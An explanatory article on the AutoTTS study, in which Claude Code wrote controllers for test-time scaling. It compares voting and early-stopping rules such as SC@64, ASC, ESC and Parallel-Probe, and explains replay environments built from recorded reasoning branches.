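# How Claude Code found a test-time scaling algorithm, and how far it beats human-designed ones: the AutoTTS study

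## What test-time scaling is and what the study did

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a trained language model answers a question, to get a better answer without changing the model. The extra computation produces more text, either one longer chain of reasoning or several attempts at the same question. Dividing up this computation requires a rule, and researchers have mostly written such rules by hand. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the rule written by Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. They call their method AutoTTS, after TTS, the usual abbreviation for test-time scaling.

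### Several attempts and a vote

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same model can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At a low temperature, the software picks the most likely tokens more often. The computation used to answer a question is usually measured in tokens, because generating them takes up most of the computation on hard questions.

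Many current models write out their working before they answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace, a text that works through the task step by step. He warns against taking "reasoning" to mean that the model thinks as people do. These traces are long. Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model used in the AutoTTS study, used about 1.27 million tokens for 64 attempts at a contest problem, or nearly 20,000 tokens per attempt.

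A single reasoning trace can go wrong early, and later steps may then build on the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, treats this as the main weakness of relying on one chain. Recent models learn in training to backtrack and correct themselves, as Raschka explains, so the survey overstates the problem when it says a chain has no mechanism for recovery. Even so, a single attempt is only one sample from many possible chains, and it may be a bad one.

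Suppose a model makes five independent attempts, called branches, at a problem whose correct answer is 12. The branches end in 12, 12, 7, 12 and 9. A vote returns 12, even though a single attempt might have returned 7 or 9.

If each branch has a 60% chance of being right, at least three of five will be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 64 about 93% of the time. Wrong answers also tend to differ from one another, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes. But voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong. If a branch is right only 40% of the time and all the wrong branches agree, the chance of a correct result falls to about 32% with five votes and about 4% with 64.

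The probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over all the chains of reasoning z that could lead to it: P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z). There are far too many chains to compute this sum. The share of branches that end in 12 estimates the probability of that answer, and more branches improve the estimate but not the model. Once the leading answer is clear, further branches use tokens without changing the result. A vote also can't return an answer that no branch has reached.

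### Width, depth, probes and controllers

Checking the branches before they finish reveals the waste. In the table below, the same five branches each take 2,000 tokens to finish, and each entry is the answer a branch would give if it stopped at that point. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the 500-token spacing is the one Zheng and colleagues used.

| Branch | After 500 tokens | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,000 (finished) |
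|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Vote | 7 | tie of 7 and 12 | 12 | 12 |

Width is the number of branches opened, which is five here. Depth is how far each branch has been written. A probe reads one entry of the table. A controller is the program that decides at each step whether to open another branch, extend one, probe one, abandon one, or stop and answer.

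Running every branch to the end uses 10,000 tokens. A controller that stopped each branch after 1,500 tokens would return the same answer using 7,500. One that ran only branches 1 and 2 to the end would use 4,000, stopping there because both gave 12. If it had run branches 2 and 3 instead, their answers would have differed and it would have needed more tokens. A controller that stopped every branch at the first column would use 2,500 tokens and return 7, the answer from three of the five branches at that point.

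That last mistake happens with real models too. Zheng and colleagues replay a geometry problem on their project page whose correct answer is 104. The first program in their demonstration stops too early and returns 196, while later versions run the branches longer and return 104. A good controller has to distinguish a lasting majority from a temporary one without using the whole table.

### Test-time scaling in 2026

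Most test-time scaling now happens inside the model's own chain of reasoning. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, attributes its adoption mainly to the long chains that models learn to produce through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check marks final answers right or wrong. He counts voting among the methods that people apply "externally", and thinks that many of the most effective methods are learned. Developers control the learned kind through settings. OpenAI, for example, offers reasoning-effort levels that run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. It also offers a separate "pro" mode, which does more model work to produce a single answer, and charges for the tokens.

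Products use width too. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the results of that Google mode to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. According to the developer guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to divide a task among subagents, which differs from a vote, where every branch attempts the whole problem.

The standard practice is still to draw many independent samples and take the majority answer or the best one, according to Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), who challenge it in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. In their experiments on ARC-AGI-3, a test of novel problem solving, a team of agents that shared notes solved as many tasks as a group four times as large whose agents worked alone. They add that independent attempts may do better when computation is limited or progress is hard to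 measure. Another method is to have one model repeatedly revise its own answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that no earlier work demonstrates that this gives better answers than parallel sampling with off-the-shelf models.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the cost of every model call, including those that choose among candidates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, solved 76.7% of 60 mathematics problems with one attempt each, at about 5 cents a problem. Three attempts and a further call to pick the best raised that to 86.7%, at about 18 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 95% with one attempt each, at about 10 cents. For a customer free to choose any model, using the stronger one was therefore both cheaper and more accurate than paying for extra attempts from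 the weaker one. Sampling many branches makes most sense when the model is fixed, perhaps because it has to run on the user's own hardware. A controller that avoids unnecessary tokens is useful in that case.

### The tests

AutoTTS used two mathematics contests and one science test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes votes easy to count. Each year's two 15-problem papers form a 30-problem benchmark, called AIME24 for 2024 and AIME25 for 2025. The other contest is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The 2025 set commonly used to test models comes from the February tournament and also has 30 problems. On sets this small, one problem changes the score of a single run by 3.3 percentage points. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice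 questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Zheng and colleagues used AIME24 to score Claude Code's programs during the search. They kept AIME25 and HMMT25 back for the final comparison and used GPQA-Diamond for one more check outside mathematics.

These tests are no longer hard for the strongest models. In 2025, Beebom's *OpenAI Launches o3-pro, Its Most Capable Reasoning Model Yet* reported that model's scores as 93% on AIME 2024 and 84% on GPQA-Diamond. The AutoTTS study mainly used four much smaller models from the Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With a vote over 64 branches, the smallest solved 21.4% of AIME24 and the largest solved 80.4%. These scores leave room for one rule to beat another, but the results describe models well below the 2026 frontier.

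### The study and its reception

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model connected to files and a command line. It can read a project, edit and run the code, and use the output to try again, with no person typing the commands. Zheng and colleagues first recorded a large stock of branches and probe answers from the Qwen3 models, so that controllers could be tested without new model output. In each of five rounds, Claude Code then read the earlier controllers, their scores and the logs of what they had done on individual questions, and wrote a new controller. The search cost about $40 and took 160 minutes.

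Zheng and colleagues posted the paper on 8 May 2026 and revised it on 12 May. Seven of the thirteen authors list the University of Maryland as their affiliation. The University of Virginia, Washington University in St. Louis, the University of North Carolina, Google and Meta have one each, and one author lists none. Six of the thirteen had also worked on Parallel-Probe, a human-designed controller from earlier in 2026 that the study uses as a comparison, so the group was partly trying to beat its own work.

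Averaged over the four models and two held-out contests, the selected controller scored 45.3% at its lower-token setting and used about 69.5% fewer tokens than a vote over 64 finished branches, which scored 45.2%. At a higher-token setting, the controller scored higher than every human-designed rule in five of the eight model-contest pairings.

Press coverage focused more on the design than on the numbers. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* added in its headline that humans probably would not have designed them. That claim comes from the authors, who write that so much coordinated complexity would be hard to reach by manual intuition alone. This is a reasonable judgment, but the experiments measured only accuracy and tokens, and nobody gave a team of people the same task with the same recordings. The Decoder also reported two limits that the authors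 acknowledge. The controllers handle only width and depth, with no tree search, and the authors have not tried an open-source coding agent.

*From Pareto to Preference* (October 2026), a paper by other researchers on controllers tailored to a user's requirements, keeps the recorded environment of AutoTTS and also has an agent rewrite the controller's code between evaluations. This suggests that the recordings are useful to others, but it doesn't show whether the original controller is as good as its authors report.

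The reduction in tokens matters more when measured against human-designed rules that already stop early than against a full vote over 64 finished branches, which uses many tokens. The results for each model matter as well as the averages, since a large gain on one model could offset losses on the other three. The results come from recordings, whereas in a running system probes may add overhead and users care about waiting time as well as tokens. People also contributed to the discovery credited to the agent. They chose the moves a controller could make, wrote the instructions, and gave Claude Code the source code of the rules it was meant to beat.

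## The human-designed rules that had to be beaten

Zheng and colleagues compared the discovered controller with four human-designed rules. SC@64 finishes 64 branches and takes a vote. ASC finishes branches one at a time and ESC in batches of eight, and both stop once the answers agree well enough. Parallel-Probe runs 64 branches side by side, checks them as they go and drops those that keep disagreeing with the majority. Each rule can open at most 64 branches.

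The token use of these rules can be measured in two ways. Total tokens include everything the model writes, which is roughly what a user pays for. Sequential tokens include only what the model must write one token after another, so they roughly determine how long a user waits. If 64 branches of 10,000 tokens run at the same time, they use 640,000 total tokens but only 10,000 sequential ones. The AutoTTS comparison uses only total tokens, which affects which of the four rules is hardest to beat.

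### SC@64

Self-consistency is the technical name for a plain majority vote over finished branches. It dates from 2022 and has no threshold to set. Since no branch depends on another, all 64 can run at once, and the wait ends when the longest one finishes. For Qwen3-0.6B on AIME24, the longest branch was about 32,700 tokens, roughly twice the average.

SC@64 is wasteful because it gives an easy question as many branches as a hard one. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-high Cost*, point out that a vote only has to find the model's most probable answer, so it doesn't need an accurate probability for every answer. They estimate that running 64 samples on every question in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, costs about $2,000 with GPT-4.

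### ASC and its confidence formula

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) proposed checking the vote after every branch. The AutoTTS study calls this rule ASC. After each branch, ASC records the answer and calculates a confidence in the leading answer. If the confidence is above 0.95, ASC returns that answer. Otherwise it starts another branch, up to the limit of 64.

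The confidence depends on two counts: v₁, the votes for the leading answer, and v₂, the votes for the runner-up. Suppose that these were the only two answers, and let p be the unknown share of branches that would give the leading one in the long run. Before any branch finishes, the formula treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the votes, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. The confidence is the probability that p is greater than one half:

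confidence = A(½, 1) ÷ A(0, 1), where A(a, b) is the area under the curve p^v₁ · (1 − p)^v₂ between a and b.

If all n branches agree, the curve is p^n. The first area is (1 − 0.5^(n+1)) ÷ (n + 1) and the second is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the confidence is 1 − 0.5^(n+1). Three branches that agree give 0.938, just below the threshold, and four give 0.969. ASC therefore stops after four branches if they all agree, using a sixteenth as many branches as SC@64.

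The leader needs more votes if a rival has any: six against one, eight against two, and nine against three. With a threshold of 0.9, three unanimous branches would be enough.

The rule's equation, as printed in the paper, leaves out the division by A(0, 1). For four unanimous branches, the undivided area is 0.194, so a program that compared it with 0.95 would not stop there. Dividing by A(0, 1), which is 0.2 in this case, gives the correct 0.969. The controller that Claude Code later wrote uses the same confidence formula.

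The formula ignores every answer below second place. If one answer has six votes and five others have one each, v₂ is 1 and ASC stops, although the leader has only 6 of the 11 votes. This is reasonable because the most common answer wins even without a majority. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a version that compares the leader with all its rivals, using a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two answers. Its accuracy was similar, but each calculation took about 101 milliseconds instead of 0.03.

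The 0.95 threshold in ASC applies to the estimated probability that an answer is the model's most common one, not that it is correct. ASC can also stop too early if the first few branches happen to agree on a wrong answer. If 60% of branches give the correct answer and the rest all give the same wrong one, the first four branches will all be wrong 2.6% of the time, and ASC will return the wrong answer. Each later check adds another chance of stopping on the wrong answer.

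In the original experiments, such mistakes were rare or cancelled out. Across 17 datasets and three models, ASC used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The savings were larger for models whose answers agreed more often, ranging from 1.9 times for Vicuna-13B to 4.4 times for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The pattern also appears on AIME24, where ASC used 75% fewer tokens than SC@64 with Qwen3-8B but only 20% fewer with Qwen3-0.6B. The smallest model's branches reach such varied answers that ASC often has to keep sampling.

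The main drawback of ASC is speed. It can't start a new branch until it has the result of the previous one, so it has to generate all its tokens in sequence.

Li and colleagues also object that ASC sends the question to the model again for every sample. In their test on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the prompt included several worked examples and the answers were short. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 72% less text with ASC than with a full vote, but each question cost slightly more because of the repeated prompts. This objection matters little for the AutoTTS contests, where the average branch is well over 10,000 tokens long and the prompt is a small part of the cost.

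### ESC and its batches

ESC, the rule that Li and colleagues proposed instead, finishes eight branches in parallel and compares their answers. If all eight agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it finishes another eight and compares only the answers in the new batch. If none of the first eight batches is unanimous, ESC has used all 64 branches and takes an ordinary vote over them.

This is a much stricter test than ASC's. If seven branches in a batch answer 12 and one answers 9, ESC samples another eight branches, while the ASC formula would put the confidence in 12 at 0.98. When 90% of a model's branches give the leading answer, a batch is unanimous about 43% of the time. At 80% the figure is about 17%, and at 60% it is below 2%. ESC therefore saves a lot of computation on questions that are easy for the model, but almost none on the others.

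The strictness protects accuracy. Using a slightly too favourable approximation, Li and colleagues calculate that a batch of eight has at most a 0.2% chance of producing a different answer from a full vote. If half of all branches give the same answer, the probability that it fills a batch of eight is 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, and over eight batches the risk can reach about 3%. This is a worst case, and a full vote is also least reliable when the contest is that close. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 scored 60.32% on MATH with either method, and ESC used 42.4 samples per question instead of 64. Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model, still needed 62.5.

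Li and colleagues present their method's lack of a tuned threshold as an advantage over ASC. The method still requires a batch size, and they offer a procedure for choosing it. The AutoTTS study uses a batch size of eight, as Li and colleagues did for MATH.

### Parallel-Probe

ASC and ESC use only finished branches. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first recorded the answers that branches would give partway through. They took 128 branches from each of four Qwen3 models for each of 90 contest problems. On average, the majority answer stopped changing at 31% of the length of the longest branch.

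That figure overstates the possible savings. The longest of 128 branches is unusually long, so 31% of its length may be a much larger share of a typical branch's length. The point can also be identified only in hindsight, so a rule deciding during the run must wait to see whether a majority lasts.

Parallel-Probe does this waiting with three settings, W, k and u:

1. Open 64 branches and write 500 tokens of each.
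2. Probe every remaining branch, by adding text that ends its reasoning and asks for a final answer. Record the most common answer as the majority at this step.
3. During the first W steps, the warm-up, neither stop nor drop anything.
4. After the warm-up, stop and return the majority answer if it has been the same for u steps in a row.
5. Otherwise drop each branch that has disagreed with the majority at every one of the last k steps. The comparison is with the majority at the time of each step, which may have changed since.
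6. Write another 500 tokens of each remaining branch and return to step 2. If the budget runs out first, take a vote among the branches that remain.

The paper tests W at 12 and 15, and k at 8, 10 and 12. With W at 12, the warm-up covers about the first 6,000 tokens of each branch, and with k at 8, a branch has to disagree for about 4,000 tokens before it is dropped. The AutoTTS paper's description of its comparison methods gives the threshold for ASC and the batch size for ESC, but no values for W, k or u, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to take these from the code.

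Zheng and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure what each contributes, using Qwen3-0.6B on AIME24 and AIME25. Without branch dropping, total tokens rose by 14.7%. Without early stopping, they rose by 8.6%, and accuracy hardly changed. Removing the warm-up saved 19.2% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 25.8% to 23.5%, which suggests that early majorities are often wrong.

They also tested a rule that stops each branch once its own answer settles, then takes a vote. With Qwen3-8B, this lowered average accuracy over the three contests from 68.6% to 63.2%. A branch can repeat the same wrong answer for a long time before correcting itself, and this rule can stop it too early. Parallel-Probe has a related weakness, because it may drop a branch that has found the right answer while most others are still wrong.

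### What the rules cost

The Parallel-Probe paper runs all four rules on the same recorded branches. The table gives averages over four Qwen3 models and three contests (AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25), computed from the paper's results for each model.

| Rule | Accuracy | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 51.3% | 1,041,000 | 31,500 |
| ASC | 51.3% | 494,000 | 494,000 |
| ESC | 51.3% | 854,000 | 155,000 |
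| Parallel-Probe | 50.9% | 786,000 | 21,100 |

If a model wrote 100 tokens a second on each branch, a user would wait about five minutes for SC@64, three and a half for Parallel-Probe, 26 for ESC and 82 for ASC. Of the three adaptive rules, only Parallel-Probe would be faster than the plain vote, SC@64.

The order is different for total tokens. ASC uses 53% fewer than SC@64, Parallel-Probe 25% fewer and ESC 18% fewer. ASC also uses fewer tokens than Parallel-Probe with each of the four models. Its average accuracy is higher than Parallel-Probe's with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, 0.1 points lower with Qwen3-4B and 0.5 points lower with Qwen3-0.6B. AutoTTS compares rules on total tokens and not on speed, so the rule to beat is mostly ASC, the oldest adaptive one, from 2023. Parallel-Probe is the most recent of the four, but its designers built it largely for speed.

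The abstract of the Parallel-Probe paper reports that the method uses "over 25.8%" fewer total tokens than SC@64, but 25.8% is the best result among the four models, whose reductions start at 22.2%. The abstract also reports up to 35.8% fewer sequential tokens, which matches the result for Qwen3-0.6B. The accuracy gap between the two methods varies by model, which the average doesn't show. On AIME24, Parallel-Probe scored 68.1% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 72.5% for SC@64, but with Qwen3-8B it scored 1.1 points higher than SC@64.

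The AutoTTS paper, which shares six authors with this one, gives the same figures for these rules except for ASC with Qwen3-4B. It reports a total of 175,700 tokens on AIME24 instead of 214,200, and lower totals for the other two contests as well. These lower totals make ASC a stronger baseline for the discovered controller on that model.

### The width–depth plane

Zheng and colleagues plot these rules by width and depth. SC@64 is at the maximum of both. ASC and ESC always run branches to full length and vary only how many they open. Parallel-Probe starts with all its branches and moves towards fewer, longer ones.

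Other published methods also fit on the plane. Answer Consistency uses a single branch and varies only how long it runs. ST-BoN opens many branches, soon cuts them down to one and finishes that one. AutoTTS presents the plane as evidence that researchers have tried only a few paths through a large space, and that a program could search for others. For example, none of the four rules starts with a few branches, extends some faster than others and opens more if the answers remain divided.

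But the plane shows only part of what a rule does. It has no axis for time, so a rule that finishes 20 branches one after another ends at the same point as one that finishes all 20 at once. It also represents all branches with a single length, although a controller may stop each at a different length.

Some methods don't fit on it, as the authors acknowledge. In a tree search, a branch can split partway, so several attempts share the same opening steps, whereas every branch in AutoTTS starts from the question. Other methods use a verifier, a separate model or program that scores answers or individual steps. A verifier can pick out a correct answer that only one branch in 64 has reached, which none of these voting rules can do.

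### Models as controllers

All four rules are fixed programs. Developers can instead train a policy to decide when a reasoning model should use more computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this line of work "Learning to Scale". Such a policy could pick up patterns that nobody thought to write into a rule, but it needs training, and its decisions are harder to inspect than a threshold.

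Prompting an existing model avoids the training. *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) gives a language model the question and a growing list of attempted solutions. After each attempt, the model either requests another from a fresh solver or stops and writes the final answer. The prompt describes what counts as enough evidence, such as independent attempts reaching the same answer by different methods. ASC counts matching answers without checking whether the reasoning behind them differs.

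With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both controller and solver, ATLAS scored 85.9% on GPQA-Diamond, five more questions out of 198 than a single attempt or a majority vote, which both scored 83.3%. It used about two attempts per question, at a total cost of 35 cents. When Qin and colleagues put the smaller Claude Haiku in charge of the same solver, the score fell to 82.8%, slightly below a single attempt. ATLAS can also handle tasks such as writing code, where a simple vote doesn't work because two correct answers may look different. However, it needs an extra call to a language model for every decision, whereas ASC's formula takes a fraction of a millisecond.

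The Parallel-Probe paper names learned controllers as a possible next step. In AutoTTS, which came three months later, the language model works only during the search and produces an ordinary program. Like the four rules above, this program makes its decisions without calling a model.

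## Building an environment from recorded reasoning

AutoTTS runs every candidate controller on the recorded branches and probe answers. Zheng and colleagues call this setting a replay environment. To build one, they first define what a controller may observe, what it may do and how much compute each action uses.

### The formal model

A controller makes one decision after another until it answers. The state is the information available before each decision, and Zheng and colleagues describe it with six symbols:

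- q is the question.
- m is the number of branches opened so far.
- I is the set of branches that are still active.
- ℓ is the depth of every branch, counted in intervals of 500 tokens.
- Z is the text written on every branch.
- Ω is the set of probe answers read so far.

The controller can take five actions:

- **Branch** opens a new branch and writes its first interval.
- **Continue** writes one more interval of an active branch.
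- **Probe** reads the answer that an active branch would give at its current depth. A controller can do this once at each depth.
- **Prune** removes a branch from the active set. Its text and probe answers stay in the state, so they can still count towards the final answer.
- **Answer** ends the run and applies the controller's own rule for choosing an answer, such as a majority vote.

The store already holds the answer each branch would give at every depth, but an answer enters the state only when the controller probes for it, so the controller cannot look ahead.

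The cost of a run is the number of intervals written on all branches, including pruned ones, plus a price κ for each probe:

cost = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ) + κ · |Ω|

Here |Ω| is the number of probe answers read. Setting κ to zero leaves probes uncounted. The recordings for *From Pareto to Preference* do count them, at about 30 tokens each, so κ would be about 0.06.

The search looks for the program π and the spending level β with the highest average score over all questions:

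score = 1[the answer is correct] − γ · cost

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. γ sets the minimum gain in accuracy that justifies each additional interval. If γ is 0.001, another 100 intervals (50,000 tokens) are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues never give γ a value. They told Claude Code to put accuracy first and tokens second, and they chose the final controller by its accuracy on AIME24 alone. The formula therefore describes the aim of the search, but they didn't use it to choose the controller.

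### The interface that Claude Code received

The programs that Claude Code wrote took these five actions indirectly, mainly through two calls. `probe_new` opens a branch, writes its first interval and returns its current answer. `probe_more` writes another interval of an existing branch and returns the updated answer. Both also report whether the branch has finished. A third call, which ASC and ESC need, reads a whole new branch through to its final answer and counts the whole branch toward the compute used. A controller prunes a branch by no longer extending it and answers by returning a value, so neither action has its own call.

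The interface thus merges continuing and probing. A controller can't write an interval without also reading an answer, so it never has to decide whether a probe is worth the compute. This makes no difference as long as probes take no compute. If they took a substantial amount, a good controller might probe rarely, and a search through this interface couldn't find such a controller.

The calls also omit the text of the branches, which the formal state includes. A controller therefore can't check whether two branches reached the same answer by different arguments, or whether one is repeating itself. It also doesn't receive the model's token probabilities, which some published rules use to measure confidence. Like the four human-designed rules, the discovered controllers can use only answers, depths and whether a branch has finished.

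### Recording the branches

The recording method comes from the Parallel-Probe study. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 branches per problem from each of the same four Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.7. According to their project page, they generated the complete branches before cutting them into intervals.

The researchers probed every branch after each 500-token interval and stored the answers. The words added for a probe don't become part of the branch, so the next interval continues from the original reasoning.

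For the 30 problems of AIME24, this produced 15,360 branches averaging about 15,000 tokens, and so roughly 460,000 probe answers. The branches vary widely in length. A branch of 8,000 tokens has 16 entries in the store, while one of 32,000 tokens has 64. Each pairing of a model and a contest has its own environment.

To test a controller, the software draws a random subset of each problem's 128 branches and runs the controller on it. It does this 64 times per problem and averages the results, so a score on a 30-problem contest comes from 1,920 runs per model.

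The repetition averages out most of the randomness in which branches a controller receives, but it can't correct for randomness in the original recording. If a model solves a problem half the time, the share of correct answers among 128 recorded branches will typically differ from 50% by about four percentage points, and all 64 repetitions share that error. The repetitions also overlap, since two random subsets of 64 branches have 32 in common on average.

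This affects comparisons between rules less, because every rule runs on the same recordings. A particular set of 128 branches may still happen to suit one rule better than another, so Zheng and colleagues overstate the case in the Parallel-Probe paper when they write that the shared pool guarantees that any difference in performance comes from the logic of the rules.

### A short run through a small store

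The table below is an invented example with four recorded branches for a problem whose correct answer is 36. Each entry is the probe answer after another 500 tokens, and a star marks the end of a branch.

| Branch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 36 | 36 | 36* | | |
| B | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 36* |
| C | 36 | 20 | 36 | 36* | | |
| D | 20 | 36 | 36 | 20 | 20* | |

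Branch D reaches the correct answer and then changes to a wrong one, which also happens in real branches. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 and other open models on GPQA-Diamond and a second benchmark. It reports that accuracy rises as the reasoning progresses, but that a notable number of branches go from right to wrong.

Suppose that a controller opens two branches and extends them together. If they disagree after three intervals, it opens a third branch. It drops a branch when the two others agree against it, and it answers when two finished branches agree. The run goes as follows:

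1. The controller opens A and B. Both give 20, which is wrong, but neither has finished. The cost so far is 2 intervals.
2. It extends both. A now gives 36 and B still gives 20. The cost is 4.
3. It extends both again and gets 36 and 15. Because they disagree, it opens C, which gives 36. The cost is 7.
4. A and C agree against B, so the controller drops B.
5. It extends A, which finishes with 36, and C, which switches to 20. The cost is 9.
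6. It extends C twice more. C returns to 36 and finishes there. The cost is 11.
7. Two finished branches agree, so the controller answers 36.

After step 4, the state has m = 3, I = {A, C}, depths of 3, 3 and 1, and seven probe answers. The whole run uses 11 intervals, or 5,500 tokens, while running all four branches to the end would use 19 intervals. In the formal model, the run consists of 3 branch actions, 8 continues, 11 probes, 1 prune and 1 answer. Through Claude Code's interface, the same run takes 3 calls to open branches and 8 to extend them.

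If probes add nothing to the penalty and γ is 0.01, the run scores 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. Running all four branches and taking a vote also gives 36 but scores 0.81. Stopping after step 1 would return 20 and score −0.02. The same recorded reasoning is therefore enough to rank all three rules without running the model again.

### Why a replay matches a live run

A stored branch can stand in for a live one because the branches are independent. When a live controller opens a branch, the model reads only the question. When the controller extends it, the model reads the question and that branch's own text, so the probabilities for the next interval are

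P(next interval | question, this branch's text so far).

This expression includes neither the other branches nor the controller's earlier decisions. The controller decides only how much of each branch to reveal. In the run above, it dropped B without reading the last three entries, but continuing B would have revealed exactly the entries in the table. Probing doesn't change the branch either, because the words the probe adds are not part of the model's later input.

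The software draws the branches at random, so a controller running on recordings, like a live one, can't choose a branch for its contents before opening it. A replay that draws up to 64 of the 128 recorded branches therefore has the same probabilities as a live run that generates new ones. If a controller was written without knowledge of the recordings, its average accuracy and token count in replay are unbiased estimates of what they would be live.

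Claude Code's controllers don't meet that condition on AIME24, because the agent revised them using earlier results there. They could overfit to these problems and branches, and the held-out contests test for this.

The match also depends on keeping the conditions of the recording. A live system would need the same model, prompt, temperature and probe wording.

### What the recordings can't represent

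Replay is no longer valid once a decision changes what the model reads. For example, if a controller passes a finding from one branch to another, the second branch would continue differently, and that continuation isn't in the store.

Recording every possibility in advance isn't practical. Suppose a controller could send just one message, containing one branch's current finding, to one other branch. With 128 branches of 30 intervals each, there are 128 × 127 pairs of sender and receiver and 30 × 30 combinations of their depths, which makes about 14.6 million continuations to record for each problem.

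Park and colleagues' study of communicating agents shows how much such a store can leave out. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Agents on a team posted findings, failures and evidence to a shared log as they worked. The comparison groups had the same resources per agent but could not communicate, and a group counted as successful if any of its members solved the game.

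Teams of three solved 4.6% of games on average, against 1.4% for three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, against 2.2% for five independent agents. It took 13 independent agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five, or 4.3 and 6.6 times as many agents. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as independent groups of the same size, but the larger groups that matched them used about four to five times as many tokens as the teams.

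The problem for a replay environment is clearest in the game LP85, which none of 64 independent attempts solved but teams of five solved 65% of the time. A store built from those 64 attempts would contain no solution, so no rule for extending, dropping or choosing among them could produce one.

Park and colleagues also describe how agents shared ideas in a harder programming task, packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made it fast enough to be useful. A third extended it to count contact with the walls. These later steps depended on messages, which agents working independently don't receive. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single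 agents.

These gains may not carry over to contest mathematics. In the games, an agent can see when it has cleared a level, and the packing task returns a score, so agents can tell which findings to copy. A branch working on an AIME problem gets no such signal. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback is less reliable, Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 were also concentrated, since teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all.

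Results for coding agents are even less favourable. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every agent could message any other. Teams built on the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, scored about the same with messages as without, and teams built on the weaker Luna lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results. The AutoTTS recordings leave out a method that can help a great deal on some tasks, but nobody has shown that it would help Qwen3 models on the contests in the study.

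A controller also can't restart from the middle of a branch, as a tree search does, because the store holds only one continuation of each partial branch. Adding one alternative at the end of every interval would take about 15 times as many tokens as the original recordings. The controller can't hand a half-finished branch to a stronger model either. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* finds that a stronger model given such a branch sometimes corrects a wrong start and sometimes stays anchored to it, so the outcome isn't predictable from the two models' separate recordings.

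Changing the prompt or the temperature raises the same difficulty, because it would produce text that isn't in the store. For example, a controller might prompt a stuck branch to try another method, add to its prompt that other branches disagree, or raise the temperature when all the answers look alike.

A recording can include some of these actions if its designers choose them in advance. The store behind *From Pareto to Preference* covers six Qwen3 models, and each branch includes up to five recorded rounds of the model revising its own work. A controller can choose which model to use and whether to run another revision. This works because a revision depends only on the branch's own text and can start only when the previous stage has ended, so each branch still has a single recorded continuation. If a revision could start after any interval, the store would grow as it does with mid-branch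 restarts.

### What the recordings cost

Zheng and colleagues don't report how many tokens they recorded, but their results for SC@64, which uses half of the 128 branches, allow an estimate. On AIME24, SC@64 used an average of 1,008,600 tokens per problem with the smallest model and 1,025,800, 886,800 and 910,800 with the other three, or 3.83 million per problem in total. Doubling that for 128 branches and multiplying by 30 problems gives about 230 million tokens for the search set.

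By the same calculation, AIME25 took about 249 million tokens and HMMT25 about 270 million, bringing the total for the three contests to roughly 750 million. If the further checks, on GPQA-Diamond and with a Llama-based model, also used 128 branches per problem, they would bring the total to about a billion. The probes, at 30 tokens each, would add about 6%, not counting the computation needed to reread each branch before it answers.

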